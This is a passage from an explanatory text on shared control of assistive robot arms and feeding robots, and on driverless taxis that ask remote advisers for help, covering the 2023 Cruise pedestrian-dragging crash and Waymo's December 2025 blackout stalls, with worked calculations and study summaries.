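The astronauts in Surface Avatar had a joystick, a force-feedback device and two working hands, but many people who use an assistive arm have much less to control it with. The arm is beside them or mounted on their wheelchair, so the signal delay is close to zero, but giving it an instruction can take a lot of effort. To put the robotic hand in any position and at any angle, the user has to control three directions and three rotations, plus the grip. A joystick controls two of these seven at a time, so the user has to keep switching between them. Some people can use only a button beside the head, a sip-and-puff tube, a few muscle signals or a brain interface.

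In the ask-or-act formula, c, the loss from interrupting such a user, is large even when the wait is short. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe a man who had access to a robotic arm with no autonomy. He said he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. Trials with their feeding robot, which planned its own movements, averaged 1.5 minutes.

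The robot also works on or near the user's body, and the user may be unable to push it away. Unlike a team that sends a rover to Mars, the user may care as much about doing the task themselves as about getting it done.

### Guessing the goal from part of a movement

A robot can save its user effort by working out what the user is reaching for and helping with the rest of the movement. The user could instead name the object or tap it on a screen, but *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that stating a goal is difficult or impossible for some people, including some who use brain interfaces. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) says that inferring the goal from movement is often faster than asking for it, and lets people change their minds halfway.

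The simplest method is to assume that the user wants the nearest object. Dragan and Srinivasa call this amnesic, because it ignores where the hand came from. They prefer a method that compares the user's path with the best path to each object. If the hand has gone far out of its way for a particular cup, the user probably doesn't want that cup. In simplified form,

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

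where the extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to the goal from here, minus the cheapest way to the goal from the start.

Suppose a white cup stands 25 cm from the robot's hand, ahead and to the right, and a blue cup stands 50 cm straight ahead. The user wants the blue cup and moves the hand 20 cm straight ahead. The white cup is now 15 cm to the right and the blue cup is 30 cm ahead. We assume the cups were equally likely targets at first and that each extra 10 cm adds one unit of penalty.

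| | White cup | Blue cup |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path from the start | 25 cm | 50 cm |
| Path so far plus shortest way on | 20 + 15 = 35 cm | 20 + 30 = 50 cm |
| Extra distance | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| Probability | 27% | 73% |

The amnesic method would choose the white cup because it is closer, while the method that uses the path so far already favors the blue one. When Dragan and Srinivasa applied both methods to recordings of people steering a robotic arm, the one that uses the path identified the right object for a much larger part of each movement. The target was always the farther object, which gave this method an advantage, but it still did better after they allowed for this.

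The software can guess wrong when one object stands behind another. The best path to the far cup then runs past the near cup, so both stay equally likely until the hand reaches the near one. A slight wobble lengthens the short path proportionally more than the long one, so the software guesses the far cup even if the user wants the near one. People also steer in ways the model doesn't account for. Some moved the arm one joint at a time, which the software treats as a detour because its model is based on straight paths.

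A list of possible goals can also leave out the right one. If the user is reaching for a spoon but the list includes only two cups, the software has to divide 100 percent of the probability between them. It needs some way to detect that neither cup is the goal and leave the steering to the user.

### Blending two commands

Once the software has a likely goal, it works out how it would move toward it and mixes this with the user's command:

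u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_robot

The user has full control when α is 0, and the robot does when α is 1. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on the software's confidence about the goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses the same formula but caps α at 0.8, because earlier studies found that people like to keep some control and correct the robot.

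For the two cups, suppose α rises evenly from 0, when both are equally likely, to 0.8, when the software is certain. At 73 percent,

α = 0.8 × (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5 ≈ 0.37

The user steers the hand forward at 10 cm a second with the joystick, but a tremor adds a leftward drift of 4 cm a second. The robot would move the hand straight ahead at the same forward speed. When α, the robot's share of the blended command, is 0.37, the hand still moves forward at 10 cm a second, but the drift falls to 0.63 × 4 ≈ 2.5 cm a second. After another 10 cm, the probability that the user wants the blue cup is about 91 percent, α is about 0.65, and the drift is down to 1.4 cm a second.

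Now suppose the software uses the amnesic method and wrongly settles on the white cup. The cup is close, so the software is confident and sets α to 0.75. The user is still pushing forward, but the hand moves right at 7.5 cm a second and forward at only 2.5. The user notices and pushes the joystick fully to the left. The hand's speed to the left is then

0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 cm a second

so it keeps moving toward the wrong cup. If both can command the same top speed, the user can turn the hand around only when α is below 0.5. A limit of 0.8 therefore guarantees the user some influence, but not enough to win an argument.

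The software can prevent this by treating the push as evidence about the goal. If it lowers α to 0.2, the hand moves left at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 cm a second, and the user regains control. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people push back quickly when the robot heads for the wrong object, and that the conflict is easy to detect early. They also proved that the arm can't get stuck permanently unless the software cancels out every command the user could give. But escaping may still take more effort than the user can manage.

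### The cost of confident help

To find out how strongly a robot should assist, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students steer a robotic arm to one of two objects by moving their own arms in front of a camera. In timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached 100 percent. In aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The target was easy to reach in half the tasks and hard in the rest, and in half of the tasks of each kind the robot first headed for the wrong object.

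Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong guess added 30 seconds, and a hard-to-reach target added 23. Every student was faster in aggressive mode when the target was hard to reach and the robot guessed correctly, but timid mode was clearly better when the robot guessed wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16 percent of cases, which implies that each wrong guess loses about five times as much time as a right one saves.

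The 16 percent figure comes from eight able-bodied students and one pair of settings, so a designer shouldn't copy it for another arm. The imbalance behind it probably holds more widely, because when the robot misunderstands a user, the user has to notice the error, undo it and then do the task.

The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster, but on easy tasks where the robot was right, some chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movement in aggressive mode without realizing that they were no longer steering. That was harmless while the robot was right, but a user who doesn't know the robot is steering may be slow to object when it goes wrong.

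One remedy is to show the user what the robot has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compares two displays drawn over a camera image. The sparse display draws a box around the robot's best guess at the object the user wants. The rich display draws a box around every candidate, labels it, and colors it from red to green according to the robot's confidence. The rich display would show that the blue cup is a close second, but gives the user more to read while steering.

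### Helping before the goal is certain

With the blending rule above, the robot gives no help while the two cups are equally likely. That is often when the user needs it, because the early part of a reach can be the longest. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, let the robot help without first choosing a goal. For each movement it could make, the software calculates the remaining cost for every possible goal, weights each by its probability and adds them up. It then makes the movement with the lowest total:

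expected cost of action a = Σ P(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

Q_g is the cost if the goal is g, given the arm's position x and the user's command u.

Suppose two cups stand 30 cm apart, and the robot's hand is 20 cm short of the midpoint between them. Each cup is 25 cm from the hand. The robot can wait, move 10 cm toward the left cup, or move 10 cm straight ahead.

| Movement | Distance left to the left cup | Distance left to the right cup | Average at 50–50 |
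|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 25 cm | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| Toward the left cup | 15 cm | 24.2 cm | 19.6 cm |
| Straight ahead | 18 cm | 18 cm | 18 cm |

Moving straight ahead helps whichever cup the user wants, so it is best until the probability that the user wants one particular cup passes about 67 percent. Heading for that cup is then better.

Javdani and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by assuming that the robot will learn the user's true goal at the next step. This makes the rest of the task seem easier than it is. It also means that the software assigns no value to asking, because it already assumes the answer will arrive without a question. A designer who wants the robot to ask "this one?" when the hand reaches the midpoint has to add that separately.

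In this method the user's command is only information for the software, which chooses the whole movement. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) notes that users report feeling less comfortable with it than with blending, even though they perform better with it in some situations.

DLR's EDAN, a wheelchair with a robotic arm, lets the user control progress through a task. Electrodes on the skin pick up muscle signals, which can express only a few commands at once. For each task, engineers write a shared control template, which divides the task into phases and defines what the user's signals do in each one. In pouring a drink, for example, a signal might first move the bottle toward the glass while the software keeps it upright. Once the bottle is in place, the same signal could tilt it. The user can go slowly, stop or reverse at any point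 without controlling all the arm's joints. The drawback, as with Justin's menu of commands, is that somebody has to program each task in advance, in this case by writing a template.

### Less effort without more satisfaction

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who had little or no use of their hands, unlike the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study, who could have picked up the objects themselves. An earlier conference paper, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues), gives more detail on what appears to be the same trial.

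The participants had lived with their injuries for almost 17 years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each to one of two ways of controlling a robotic arm. The manual group used separate commands to move the gripper forward, back, left, right, up and down, and to turn it about three axes. The autonomous group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm reached for it and grasped it. Both groups fetched six household objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor, in three weekly sessions of one to two hours each.

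By the end, the manual group had improved with practice and took about as long as the autonomous group, but the autonomous group needed far less effort. *Clinical Activities*, the team's own account from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, shows that the manual group caught up only on the higher shelf. The autonomous group was still faster near the floor, where the gripper often blocked the view and objects lay at awkward angles.

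The participants then rated how the arm affected their lives, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| | Manual group | Autonomous group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Average | 2.19 | 2.00 |

This trial suggests that sparing people a lot of effort did not make them noticeably more satisfied. Researchers often cite it as evidence that disabled users prefer manual control, but it can't support that claim. The difference between the groups' average scores is small compared with the differences among users, and the autonomous group gave the higher score for self-esteem. Each group also rated only the mode it used, so the scores don't show which mode users would choose.

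In the autonomous group, people who had to click more were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while the link was weak in the manual group (−0.30). The groups were tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because extra clicks in autonomous mode probably meant that the robot had failed, while extra clicks in manual mode were part of the person's own work. Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's. In exit interviews, participants saw the benefit of autonomy, but those in the manual group also said they liked being in charge.

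### Ten people and a robot with a fork

Feeding is harder to delegate to a robot, because a meal takes dozens of movements toward the face. Companies have sold feeding robots for decades, but most recent ones are no longer on the market. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) suggests that those robots may have relied too much on fixed movements, which missed food, dropped it or strained users' necks.

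The robot in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study uses a camera and a force sensor to pick up pieces of fruit with a fork. Ten people with limited mobility, aged 28 to 57, tried it in a laboratory. They first ate with a fully autonomous version, for which they only had to choose the fruit. In a second study, they used a low-autonomy version that also asked them how to spear the fruit, at what angle to bring it to the mouth, and when. Three partly autonomous versions each made one of these choices automatically. Each of these three ran once without errors and once with a deliberate mistake, from which the robot recovered on the next try.

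The answer to the question in the paper's title was a cautious no. Participants found the low-autonomy version more work than the fully autonomous one, but no more work than the partly autonomous ones. On average, they were slightly more willing to use the low-autonomy version every day than the partly autonomous ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with ten participants the study could easily have missed a real preference.

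The number of choices helps explain why partial autonomy disappointed people. Over a 30-bite meal, a user makes 120 choices with the low-autonomy version (four per bite), 90 with the partly autonomous versions, and 30 with the fully autonomous version. Someone making 90 choices still has to watch the robot throughout the meal. Diners would also place little value on most of these choices, such as whether a fork should enter a strawberry vertically or at an angle.

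The clearest difference was between users. People with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort, and on average across all the autonomy questions. One man with a very high spinal injury wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. People with milder impairments expected more of the robot, perhaps because they compared it with what they could do themselves.

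Participants preferred voice commands when they ate alone but rated a touchscreen or button interface higher when they ate with a caregiver, because talking to the robot interrupted the conversation. They tended to feel safer with a fast robot when alone and with a slow one in company, when they paid it less attention, but this difference could be due to chance.

In return for more autonomy, the users said they would accept, on average, a robot that failed to pick up food about 30 percent of the time and made a mistake in bringing it to the mouth about 25 percent of the time. At a 30 percent failure rate, picking up 30 bites would take about 43 attempts (30 ÷ 0.7). These figures refer only to harmless mistakes that the robot quickly corrected.

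One participant suggested that the robot act alone until it fails, then ask him how to proceed. The robot would ask for help when the user's answer is most useful, provided that it notices the failure.

### Ten meals at home

Nanavati and colleagues designed their robot around such failures, working with two co-authors who had quadriplegia, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko. Schrenk helped list what could go wrong in a meal: the user may cough or join a conversation, the food may fall off the fork, or the home network may fail. He observed that users could deal with many of these problems themselves if the robot let them. The team therefore made a web app control the sequence of steps, so the user can pause the robot, send it back, choose another action or steer the arm directly.

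They first tested it with Ko and five other people in a cafeteria, offices and a conference room. Everyone chose a meal, such as pizza or salmon, and selected each bite by touching or pointing to it in a camera image. The robot picked up the food on 65 to 88 percent of attempts. By the 30 percent standard from the earlier study, it was reliable enough for four of the six. A typical bite took between one and nearly two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Most participants still rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. Usability ratings ranged from an F, given by a man who could already feed himself with his own device, to an A+.

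Ko then used the robot at home for five days. Schrenk had planned to do this but died some months before. Ko ate ten meals with the robot, some in his wheelchair and some in bed, while researchers set it up, cut the food and monitored the software. The robot picked up at least 80 percent of the bites on its own in only five of the ten meals. Reflections from Ko's forehead sometimes interfered with the face detection, so a caregiver put a cap on him. Once, a damaged camera mount made the fork miss the center of the food. Ko sometimes let the robot move the fork above a bite, then paused it and steered the rest of the way himself.

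Some of these meals would probably have ended early with a less flexible robot. Ko said he would have been frustrated if the robot had kept failing and he could not take over. Eating with the robot took perhaps three times as long as being fed, but he found it "weirdly empowering" to decide for himself how to eat.

Ko could eat with the robot while he watched television or while a caregiver did the laundry. He had hoped to eat while working too, but he couldn't, because he types by dictation and can't dictate while chewing, and he had to keep an eye on the robot. He enjoyed using it most at dinner, when nobody was in a hurry. On busy mornings, his caregivers sometimes had no time to set it up. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", which still requires somebody to be on hand.

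Ko is a single user who helped develop the robot, so he is likely to be more patient and skilled than most, and Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that he may be biased. But his meals show how a person uses control when a robot fails in ways its designers didn't plan, which a laboratory study with staged errors can't show.

### Saving effort or keeping control

Some researchers and users think a robot restores independence mainly by saving effort. On this view, a person who needs 45 minutes to steer a piece of fruit to his mouth has complete control of the robot but can't practically eat. Letting the robot handle the movements makes eating practical, and each further question it asks makes eating harder again. The higher ratings from people with severe impairments support this view, as does one man's wish to give a single command.

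The opposing view is that control is a large part of what users want. Caregivers already feed people faster and more reliably than any robot. If users mainly wanted efficient feeding, few would want to replace a caregiver with an arm that takes a minute or more per bite. Someone who lets a robot decide may come to depend on it much as they depended on the caregiver.

Both sides are partly right, because users don't value all decisions equally. Ko wanted to choose his food, see what the robot would do, and take over when it failed. But when the researchers discussed letting him adjust the robot's 3D model of obstacles, he told them to automate it completely. The man who wanted to give a single command still wanted to set the speed. People seem willing to hand over most decisions about movement, but much less willing to give up decisions about what they eat, when they eat it and how to handle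 problems. A study that compares "more" with "less" autonomy can miss this difference if it automates choices that users don't care about.

*Preserving Sense of Agency*, a 2025 study, asked people to rate four levels of robot autonomy and rank them for various household tasks. They preferred robots that gave them control significantly more strongly when the task was risky, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. But they still largely felt in charge of a robot that acted alone if they had programmed it themselves. They felt less in charge when the robot acted on its own initiative or when somebody else had programmed or operated it. Users may therefore be able to keep control by setting rules in advance, which takes less effort during a meal than approving each bite.

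In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robotic arm shared control with them, instead of calculating the best level of assistance for each person. All 17 found a setting they were content to keep. This approach makes sense because users are the best authority on how much help they want. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, likewise concluded that the right blend of user and robot control depends partly on the individual. But a preference formed in an hour may change after months of daily use, so the setting should stay easy to change.

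Studies in this field are usually small because few people qualify and taking part can be tiring. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues recruited 24 people with limited arm movement for *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, but even they had to spread participants over three input devices. Designers can't reliably estimate from any of these studies what percentage of users want a given level of autonomy, which is another reason to let each user choose.

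### Who moves the fork to the mouth

Users can't be allowed to choose every setting, because some would make the robot dangerous. On Nanavati and colleagues' robot, a sensor on the fork measures force, and the arm abandons its movement if the force passes a limit. The limit is 1 newton, about the weight of 100 g, while the fork approaches the face. It is 4 newtons for most other movements and around 50 for picking up food, because the fork has to pierce things like broccoli. The software must therefore apply the right limit to each movement. If it used the food limit near a face, the fork could push about fifty times harder than intended before stopping.

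A force limit takes effect only after the arm touches the user, which is too late to protect an eye. Both feeding robots therefore keep the arm out of a zone around the user except during the final approach. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also slowed the arm near the face and had an operator sit beside it, ready to stop it. Ko's robot approached at eye level no matter how he adjusted it, and Nanavati and colleagues list an approach from below as an improvement still to be made.

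Their robot has a separate program, called a watchdog, that checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the emergency stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm stops if it receives no all-clear for half a second. At the slower of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' two speeds, a joint turns at 0.1 radians a second near the face. If the fork were 60 cm from that joint, it would travel

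0.1 × 60 × 0.5 = 3 cm

before the arm stopped. At the faster speed it would travel 6 cm. Slow movement near the face is what makes a delay of half a second tolerable.

Someone who controls a feeding robot by voice or with a mouth joystick can't use either while chewing or coughing, so the team placed a separate stop button where each user could reach it. The robot also needs a way to back out slowly, because stopping may not be enough. Two people in the 2020 study could hardly move their necks, so the robot had to put the food inside their mouths. If the arm froze at that moment, they could not lean away from the fork.

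The robot also needs a signal to start the last movement toward the mouth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' fully autonomous version approached when it saw an open mouth, because caregivers had told the researchers they look for the same cue. This cue takes no effort from the user, but people also open their mouths to talk, yawn or cough. A camera that checks only for an open mouth can't tell the difference, though a caregiver usually can. In the low-autonomy version, the robot waited for the user's command.

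By default, Nanavati and colleagues' robot arm waits for the user's command before approaching. Users can turn on an automatic mode, in which the arm approaches once it detects a face at about the expected distance. A detected face is an even weaker sign that someone is ready to eat, so this mode relies on the user having chosen it and being able to pause the arm.

Both the robot and the user can safely have the authority to stop, because a needless stop only delays one spoonful, whereas a needless approach could injure someone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, designed a yogurt-feeding robot that could take corrective action when its software detected something abnormal or when the user asked. A later version, described in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), fed eight people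 with motor impairments in a laboratory and Henry Evans, who has severe quadriplegia, at his home.

When poor light made the face detection unreliable, Ko decided he didn't want the robot to approach him by itself. He steered the arm to his mouth instead, which at first took many commands. He then found a resting position from which he could bring the fork straight to his mouth with one button, because only a single joint had to turn.

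## Driverless taxis that call for remote advice

Jonathan Ko could take over from his feeding robot because he was sitting next to it. A driverless taxi often has nobody inside who can take over, so it sends requests for help to an office that may be on another continent. The signal takes a fraction of a second, but taxis with this kind of help have still failed in San Francisco. In October 2023, a Cruise taxi acted without remote advice after misclassifying a collision, and in December 2025, Waymo taxis stood in the road waiting for answers because too many of them had sent requests at once.

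### Advice and remote driving

In early 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their staff help driverless vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff only give advice and that its trucks follow it only when they can do so safely. Waymo works in much the same way. When a car finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a question to a shared pool of advisers, and an available adviser with the right training answers. The car may need to know something as simple as whether its cabin is clean, or it may need a path around an obstacle. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend and explains that the car stays in control while it waits.

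According to Waymo's letter to the senator, advisers answer in seconds on average, and the car resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. The advisers don't watch the cars between questions, so they judge each situation without having followed the trip. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 advisers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

Remote driving is a form of teleoperation, so even a short delay matters. Waymo's median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for advisers abroad, and a car at 40 km/h covers 2.8 m in that time. The car would have moved 2.8 m by the time a remote driver saw the road, and it would travel another 2.8 m before a command reached it. This delay is acceptable for advice because the car deals with anything that changes in the meantime. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the 2026 report by Markey's office, says that Tesla lets its staff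 drive a car remotely at up to 16 km/h. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 3 km/h, but said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's advisers are in a real sense drivers, even if they don't fully control the car. In one case that supports him, the National Transportation Safety Board, a US accident investigator, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an adviser gave it wrong information. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show that the path is blocked. But if it requests advice because its software can't interpret a situation, it has little basis for checking whether the advice is right.

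All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how much spare capacity the advisers have.

### The Cruise collision, second by second

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the collision of 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into a single timeline. Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports put Cruise in the best possible light, which makes their findings against the car more convincing.

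The car had no passengers and was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal.

| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane. The car speeds up from 9 to 22 km/h, predicting that she will be clear in time |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
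| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car's software orders it to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
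| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

Exponent found that the car could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. A rough calculation agrees. The car was moving at 8.2 m/s, and with hard braking at 8 m/s² it would need

8.2² ÷ (2 × 8) = 4.2 m

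to stop. That leaves 2.4 m, or 0.29 seconds, for the software to react. It took 0.53 seconds. The software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed, but it did not consider that they might collide. It then tracked her only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. It eventually braked for an unidentified object in the road.

### How pulling over caused a second injury

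Engineers call the fallback state of a driverless car a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. Cruise's software could stop the car where it was or pull it over first, depending on the type of collision. After a frontal impact like this one, the car should have stayed where it was.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found behind the decision to pull over. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car, which was already in the lane next to the kerb. The first two errors occurred because the car's own body largely hid her from its laser scanners at such close range. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not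 identify them as part of a person.

The car dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. It might have gone on for 30 m if her body had not made a wheel slip. The car stopped because the slip exceeded a limit, and the software never recognized what was wrong.

The remote staff had no chance to prevent this, because the car moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It was already pulling over when they connected. They told investigators they could see and hear the bumps, so they would probably have told the car to stay still if it had waited for them.

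Waiting would have cost very little in comparison with the possible harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking a lane for a minute costs other road users $50 and dragging a person does $5 million of harm. If an adviser would reliably spot someone under the car, it should wait a minute whenever the chance of this is above

50 ÷ 5,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The car had just braked for an object that its software treated as a possible person, so the true chance was far higher. Koopman recommends that after any collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have made its cars quick to clear the road because the public had criticized them for blocking traffic.

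Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, telling the US road safety regulator NHTSA that a car might try to pull over when it should stay still. But the industry has not agreed that a car should wait for a person after a collision. Waymo told Markey that its cars alert an adviser after a collision and are designed to pull over with or without the adviser's confirmation. Pulling over without waiting may be safer on a fast road, where a stopped car is a hazard, but only if the car can tell that nobody is trapped.

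The remote staff also needed someone to report the incident to. Koopman found no sign that they or Cruise called the emergency services, and a bystander called them. Members of Cruise's crisis team did not clearly tell one another about the dragging until more than six hours later. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, after a dispute over whether the company had disclosed the dragging. Cruise later stopped operating.

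### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where all vehicles stop and take turns to go. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation from a remote adviser that it should proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

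In a timeline of the day for California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions until an adviser replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, after city officials had asked people to stay home, and resumed it the next day in most areas.

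Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the system recorded that they could not proceed without help. The stops totaled at least 53 hours. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the car drove on by itself after over 96 percent of them, which leaves up to 64 stops where someone had to move the car.

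The city's transport agency described the effects in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday:

- At about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was in the way.
- A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
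- Another blocked a fire crew on the way to a fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told driverless car companies to avoid the area.
- One public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes behind a stopped car.

The first of these happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so a shortage of advisers may not explain all the trouble. The city's count is probably too low, since its staff had more urgent work than recording Waymo stops. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* also reports that cars lost contact when mobile service failed, while Waymo's filing mentions only the backlog. Extra advisers could shorten a backlog but could not help a car with no signal.

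The same power cut also overloaded the staff of Waymo's hotline and customer support. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. TTNews (2025) describes a passenger who gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked. Waymo had already had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

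### How a queue forms

On an ordinary day, cars need help at unrelated moments, so one car's question rarely coincides with many others. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to ask. Suppose that 70 advisers each take half a minute to answer, so together they can handle 140 questions a minute. In the dark area, 800 cars each drive for two minutes between lights and ask at every one. (Apart from the number of advisers, these figures are invented.) If every car got its answer in half a minute, the fleet would send 800 ÷ 2.5 = 320 questions a minute. The advisers can't keep up, so the wait W grows until

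800 ÷ (2 + W) = 140

which gives a wait of about 3.7 minutes at every light. If the cars asked at only every third light, they would send about 123 questions a minute, and the same advisers could cope.

Under the ask-or-act formula, checks that made sense for a small fleet stopped making sense because both the wait, T, and the loss per minute, k, rose. T went from seconds to minutes, and k rose because each stopped car added to the congestion around it and could block an ambulance. But the rule for asking stayed the same. According to Waymo's filing, the cars wait until an adviser deals with their request, much as the first version of the office agent Friday waited for its user. Whatever authority the car had over its movements, it effectively needed an adviser's approval on this question.

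A time limit would help, but the car needs something safe to do when the limit runs out. Crossing the junction without advice may be dangerous. Parking before the junction would usually be better, if there is space and the car has checked its surroundings more carefully than Cruise's car did.

### What Waymo changed, and what regulators found

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when its cars' requests for advice about failed traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. In the worked example, this moves the fleet from a request at every light toward one at every third. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to require backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup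 staff would also help with emergencies nobody had thought to program for, though most of the staff would have nothing to do on a normal day.

California's regulators said they were looking into the outage, but the detailed figures come from Waymo and the city, which both have an interest in how people see it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first declined to give the number of stopped cars, calling it a trade secret.

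Waymo aimed its fix at power cuts, but the next mass disruption came during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, when Waymo cars added to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events.

In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. More remote advisers would prevent that error only if the cars detected when they needed advice.

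### Which lessons apply to other robots

A taxi company can shorten the wait for an answer by hiring more staff, which would do little for a Mars rover. A taxi can also stop, unlike a lander, but it then takes up space other people need. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but several can close a street. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that during the power cut six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Designers of any fleet therefore need to test what happens when many robots enter the fallback state at once.

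When many robots run the same software, a single cause can make many of them ask for help at once. If a hospital's lifts fail, all its delivery robots may ask for help within minutes, even if one person can normally look after them easily. A feeding robot doesn't have to queue for help because its user is also its adviser.

But when many robots send the same question, one person can sometimes answer for all of them. For example, one person can mark a blackout on the map for all of Waymo's cars in the area. The marking has to be right, because a mistake would affect every one of those cars.

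## What safety standards and law require of a robot that decides for itself

When a taxi can't reach an adviser, only its own software can keep it from making a dangerous mistake. Much of that software is too complex to verify, meaning engineers can't prove it will always behave safely, because they can't list every scene a camera might record or work out what a learned controller would do in each one. However, they can put a much simpler program between that controller and the motors.

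### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers call this run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the simplex architecture. A complex controller does the robot's normal work. A safety controller, simple enough to verify, can do little more than bring the robot to a safe condition. A monitor checks the robot many times a second and switches to the safety controller before the robot crosses a limit.

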